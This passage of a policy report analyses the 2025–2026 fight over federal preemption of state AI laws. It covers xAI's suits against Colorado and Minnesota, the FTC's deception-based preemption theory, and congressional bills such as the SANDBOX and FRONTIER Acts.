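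The department first claimed that the act forced companies to discriminate. It argued that a company liable for disparate impact (worse results for one group than for another) would adjust its system by race or sex to remove the difference. The state could reply that the act covered only differences that were already unlawful, but the department argued that companies would make these adjustments in advance, "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". Its second claim was that the act permitted discrimination by exempting systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". This claim is easier to tie to the act's text, but a court that accepted it might strike out only the exemption.

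No court has ruled on either claim. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement to pause enforcement, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Weiser may not open investigations or bring cases under the 2024 act, or under any replacement passed in the same session, over conduct that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The order's wording does not limit the pause to xAI, though Cooper and colleagues describe it as protecting that company.

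Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement law, S.B. 26-189, on May 14. It relies mainly on notices to consumers, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit may have led legislators to act sooner, but Polis and Weiser had both criticized the 2024 act long before the suit was filed. xAI had not requested an injunction when the Clearinghouse last updated its docket on November 16. The case remains open and on hold, and the pause covers a law that xAI has not yet challenged in detail.

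### *xAI v. Ellison*: Minnesota

Minnesota's law bans "nudification" technology, which adds realistic nudity to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. It took effect on August 1, 2026. xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, arguing that the ban restricted speech because of its content and covered too much lawful expression. Two days later it asked for an emergency order. The court refused on July 31 because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed.

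The Justice Department then filed a statement of interest supporting xAI, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports. Such a statement gives the court the federal government's views without making the government a party to the case.

On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank also denied a preliminary injunction, again mainly because of xAI's delay. He found that the company faced no irreparable harm and that the public interest "steeply" favored the state, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI appealed the same day, and the appeal seems to have been undecided as of early December.

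Neither case has settled whether a state may regulate AI in these ways, and neither court considered whether federal law preempts the state's law. The Colorado order records an agreement, and the Minnesota ruling was based on timing and harm. A third xAI suit, against California's law on disclosing training data, was before a federal appeals court in April after a district judge refused to block the law.

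The Minnesota case also shows the limits of the order's exceptions. Section 8(b) protects state laws on child safety, on AI data centers and computing infrastructure (except for general permitting reforms), and on states' own purchase and use of AI, but only in the legislative recommendation that White House advisers had to write for Congress. The Justice Department can still sue over a child safety law, and agencies can still withhold grants because of one. Minnesota's ban protects adults as well as children, so it may not count as a child safety law. Still, the department's support for xAI suggests that a protective purpose will not keep a state law safe from challenge.

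### The FCC and the FTC

The order asks the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. California's and New York's frontier laws are likely targets. The FCC would have to argue that the Communications Act gives it power over AI, and its chairman, Brendan Carr, has said the agency was "taking a look" at this. But the act covers telecommunications services, and AI models are not telecommunications. Courts have also become less willing to let agencies find large new powers in old statutes. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption whom Bullock quotes, calls the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The FCC could act before Commerce publishes its list, but nothing requires it to.

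The FTC has gone further. The order gave it until March 11 to explain when the ban on deceptive business practices in section 5 of the FTC Act preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". On July 1, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement. Comments closed on July 31, and the statement was still a proposal on November 29.

The proposal treats a company as deceptive if it steers an AI model toward an undisclosed goal instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The company's motive does not matter, so following a state law is no defense. A state law that requires such steering would therefore conflict with section 5. The FTC argues that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

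This theory has a gap, because a company deceives its customers only if it misleads them. Where disclosure is enough to prevent that, a company could change a model's outputs, tell users what it had done and comply with both laws. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the FTC itself treats disclosure as the way to comply, although it sets a high bar. The 2024 Colorado act required only reasonable care to avoid discrimination that was already unlawful, plus paperwork and disclosure, so it did not require untruthful outputs either.

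By July Colorado had also repealed the rules that the FTC objected to (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The proposal also names the replacement law, according to Spencer Fane, but the FTC has even less basis for objecting to a law that mainly requires notices.

*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) replies that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". This is a good objection to treating the policy statement as binding on states, since such statements generally are not. It is a less complete answer to the FTC's argument that the statute itself preempts state law. Courts would have to decide that question, and they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The FTC's history also favors EPIC. Bullock found no earlier case of the FTC using its deception rule to preempt a state civil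 rights or consumer protection law, and under President Biden the agency had warned that selling racially biased algorithms could itself violate section 5.

The statement could still affect companies before any court rules on it. A business that adjusts a model to satisfy a state regulator would have to consider whether the FTC might accuse it of deception. The law firm Steptoe advises companies to check that their public claims about accuracy match what they design their models to do.

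### How states responded

CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the order had opponents in both parties. Four days after the signing, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Some Democrats were more sympathetic to the order's aims. Polis had supported the moratorium, and he and Weiser, who had to defend Colorado's act in court, had both complained of a "state-by-state patchwork".

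Legislatures slowed only slightly, by Brennen's count of laws enacted by July 1. Illinois adopted its frontier law seven months after the order, and Republican-controlled states passed more than half of the year's chatbot laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, also found bipartisan interest in AI regulation in its review of the year (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

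Lawmakers largely gave up on broad rules against AI bias and wrote narrower ones, the Associated Press found in the June report carried by ABC News. The report attributes the change to governors who had vetoed or derailed the earlier bills as too hard on the industry. The order may have strengthened those governors' position, but lawmakers had begun narrowing their bills before Trump signed it.

Meanwhile, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked for more federal regulation on September 24, urging Congress to set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). On October 14 eight states sued OpenAI under their general laws against unfair and deceptive practices, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing,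 according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The executive order focuses on "State AI laws" and does not clearly cover these general laws.

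## Bills in Congress: from the SANDBOX Act to the FRONTIER Act

An ordinary bill can displace state law directly, without a link to the budget or a favorable court ruling. It is the hardest route, though, because passing one usually requires support from both parties in the Senate. The first of the bills, from September 2025, would not have changed state law. By July 2026, the leading bill would have replaced much of the three state frontier laws with a federal safety regime.

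### Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Ten weeks after the Senate struck his moratorium, Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (2025), which would let AI companies ask for temporary relief from federal regulations. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the program. Anyone under federal jurisdiction could apply if they had a business incorporated or based in the United States, or planned to set one up within about six months. OSTP's director could also apply, and companies could then ask to use the resulting waiver.

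Applicants would have to name each rule they wanted waived, describe the foreseeable risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive practices, and explain how they would reduce those risks. The bill defines economic damage narrowly, as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". That definition might not cover someone who lost money through a faulty automated loan decision.

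The agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to decide, with one 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, OSTP would presume that it had no objection. If it refused, the applicant could appeal to OSTP's director, who could approve the waiver anyway. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement. Companies would have to report harm to consumers within 72 hours, and consumers would keep their existing rights to sue.

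The waivers would cover only federal agency rules. OSTP would share information with similar state programs and accept joint applications, but a company with a federal waiver would still have to obey state AI laws. The bill does not affect any law that the waiver does not include, which makes it difficult for a company to argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that a deliberate federal choice displaces a state rule on the same subject.

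Cruz presented the SANDBOX Act as the first step in a wider AI framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The bill did not address the patchwork of state AI laws, which another part of the framework covered.

The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, warned that the White House could "dole out favors to Big Tech companies", especially those that donate to Trump (*Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*). The appeal process lends this objection some support, because a president's own staff could overrule, for instance, the Food and Drug Administration on a rule for medical software. Cruz answered that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies would still follow "the same laws as everyone else" (*Senator Cruz pitches two-year waiver on AI rules*). Companies would still be subject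 to statutes, state laws and private lawsuits, but a waiver would excuse one company from a rule that still binds its competitors. Legisletter's *S. 2750* lists no action on the bill after September 10, 2025, when it went to Cruz's own committee.

### The 2025 defense bill

Republican leaders returned to preemption in November 2025 through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort, and Trump publicly called for a single federal standard.

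The Byrd Rule does not apply to the defense bill, so the provision would not have had to affect the budget. But the bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Republican leaders also seem never to have published an agreed text, so opponents had to argue against preemption in general.

The opposition was much the same as in the summer. On November 25 a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general urged congressional leaders to reject the proposal, arguing that regulators need to be able to respond quickly to a fast-changing technology. About 280 state legislators signed a separate letter, slightly more than had opposed the moratorium. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the right place for the provision, and the final text left it out. Trump signed his executive order days later. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, treats the order as the White House's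 fallback after the provision failed (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*).

### The White House framework of March 2026

The December order called for a legislative recommendation from White House advisers, who published it on March 20, 2026. They urged Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development is inherently interstate and affects national security. Under their proposal, states also could not burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalize developers when other people misuse their models.

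The framework would leave in place general laws against fraud and laws protecting consumers and children. States could also keep their zoning powers over data centers and their rules on their own use of AI. But the framework would displace many other state laws. The frontier laws would almost certainly be preempted because they regulate development. California's automated-decision rules would also be at risk because they put duties on businesses for using AI in decisions that are lawful when a person makes them.

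The advisers also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Congress would therefore have removed the duties that states impose on frontier developers and replaced them with little, which was the main complaint about the 2025 moratorium.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that combined preemption with federal duties for frontier developers. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Developers would have to disclose information about their models, undergo outside audits and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

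The 269-page draft had supporters in both parties, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Industry groups had objections too, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action.

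The three-year limit made the draft less drastic than the House moratorium, and a federal regime would have applied during those years. But the phrase "targeting the development of AI models" is loose and could have covered laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as California's requirement that developers disclose their training data.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors dropped the workforce and research titles and introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on July 23 as H.R. 9925. Its preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's but has no end date.

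The bill applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold the states use. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain a federally licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Since the states reserve their heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, the federal bill would reach some well-funded laboratories with few sales.

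A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the verifiers. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of up to 90 days.

Section 9(b) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that deploy AI, protections for minors, and rules on their own procurement. California's automated-decision rules and this year's chatbot laws should therefore remain in force. The clause lacks the "undue or disproportionate burden" test that critics attacked in the Blackburn–Cruz compromise.

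The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean duties that a state adopts after the federal act, which would leave the existing frontier laws in force. It could also mean duties beyond those in the act, which would let states keep rules that match the federal ones. The sponsors intend neither reading, at least for the existing laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. A court would probably give weight to that purpose, but the summary is not part of the statute.

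Section 9 also protects anyone who builds an AI model, including developers too small to have any duties under the rest of the bill. The Under Secretary may raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If a cheaply trained model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could fall below the federal threshold while section 9 stopped states from requiring an audit or an incident report. Congress could close this gap by limiting preemption to the developers that the bill regulates.

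On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan called for a federal floor instead of a ceiling. In her December essay, she says she is also strengthening the bill's safety provisions. Outside evaluators would work inside the largest laboratories, companies would report near misses as well as incidents, and the government could order specific fixes. She also praises Illinois for passing the country's first annual audit requirement, although her own July bill would have displaced it.

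### Would the Illinois audit rule survive?

Under the House moratorium, Illinois could have passed its audit rule but not enforced it before July 2035, seven and a half years after the first audits are due. No federal audit would have replaced it. None of the moratorium's exceptions would have covered the rule, because it adds duties for AI companies instead of removing obstacles, applies specifically to them, and carries civil rather than criminal penalties.

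Section 9(b) would probably displace the rule too. The bill defines auditing to include outside checks on a developer's risk policies and on its compliance with safety requirements, which Illinois requires. The state's best defense would rest on the word "new", since its law would predate the federal act.

If that defense failed, Illinois would lose its law, but the FRONTIER Act would require a very similar audit. Like the Illinois law, it requires an annual check of whether a company follows its own framework, with an assessment of internal controls and an explanation of each material deviation. It has similar rules on conflicts of interest and the same 30-day deadline for publishing a redacted report. For the largest companies, it also requires the licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

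Illinois would mainly lose control over enforcement. Its attorney general could sue under the federal act, but only after opting in through procedures that the Under Secretary "may" but need not establish. If the US attorney general sued first over the same violation, Illinois could not bring its own case while that one was pending, even if the federal case was more lenient.

If the federal law set only a floor, the Illinois rule would probably survive. A company could obey both laws, and a single audit might satisfy both if it covered each law's requirements. But neither law is clearly more protective. The federal audit requirement covers companies with less revenue, and its penalties of up to $1 million a day could quickly exceed the Illinois maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation. Only the Illinois law sends the report to the state's emergency management agency. A court might favor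 the federal law if it compared the two as a whole, but keep the stricter parts of the Illinois rule if it compared them provision by provision.

Other cases would be easier to judge. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is plainly weaker than a federal 72-hour deadline, so a federal floor would override it.

Congress would have to decide who makes these comparisons. Federal medical privacy rules define when a state law is "more stringent", and courts apply the definition as disputes arise. Under the federal financial privacy statute, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determines whether a state law gives consumers greater protection. For AI, the obvious agency would be the Commerce Department, which Trump has already ordered to draw up a list of "onerous" state laws. Leaving the decision to courts would be slower and could produce different answers in different parts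 of the country, but the answers would depend less on who was president.

### Companies, campaign groups and unions

AI companies mostly agree that a national standard would be useful but disagree about how much it should regulate. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI bills in March 2025. Anthropic's chief executive opposed the ten-year moratorium and argued for a federal transparency standard. Leading the Future, which a16z and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped fund, raised about $125 million in 2025 and campaigns for a national framework in place of state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

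The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say they listened to their critics. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed the June draft, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the bill and presented it as an alternative to a 50-state patchwork. The narrower preemption clause addresses some of consumer groups' objections, since it leaves most consumer protection laws alone. The final bill does less for unions worried about jobs, because it has no workforce title.

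State attorneys general opposed both the moratorium and the defense-bill provision, but 26 of them asked Congress in September 2026 for a federal framework. They have consistently objected to losing their own powers. Federal minimum standards that states could exceed would largely meet that objection. The FRONTIER Act meets it only in part, because it would let attorneys general enforce federal rules but would not let states strengthen them.

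Supporters of a ceiling think a floor would defeat the purpose. In October Cantwell published her own framework for frontier AI. Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute replied that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute" (Londono, 2026, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*). The three frontier laws are still very similar, but his argument would be stronger if more states followed Illinois and required audits with different standards.

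### What the midterms changed

Congress did little on AI before the elections. In late September, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a fairly weak one on the electricity costs of data centers, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Democrats then won both houses and will take control in January 2027.

Trahan reads the results as a vote for AI rules. She points out that voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers and chose limits in all but one. This is good evidence that people dislike unchecked data center construction near their homes, but much weaker evidence about preemption, because even the White House framework would leave zoning to the states. The news outlet Transformer, in "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026), judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and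 ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring safety rules did well.

The elections make another moratorium without federal rules very unlikely, since Democrats will decide which bills get a vote. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Londono sees an opening for light regulation, because any bill must satisfy both a Congress that wants stricter rules and a president who wants fewer (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). The White House wants preemption most from such a deal, so Democrats could offer some of it in exchange for stronger safety duties. Trahan's call for a floor suggests she now expects to give up less than she offered in July.

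In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, although they think a federal standard is now possible. As of early December, Republicans do not seem to have publicly tried again to attach preemption to a year-end bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no progress on H.R. 9925 since it went to two House committees on July 23. That bill and the SANDBOX Act will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
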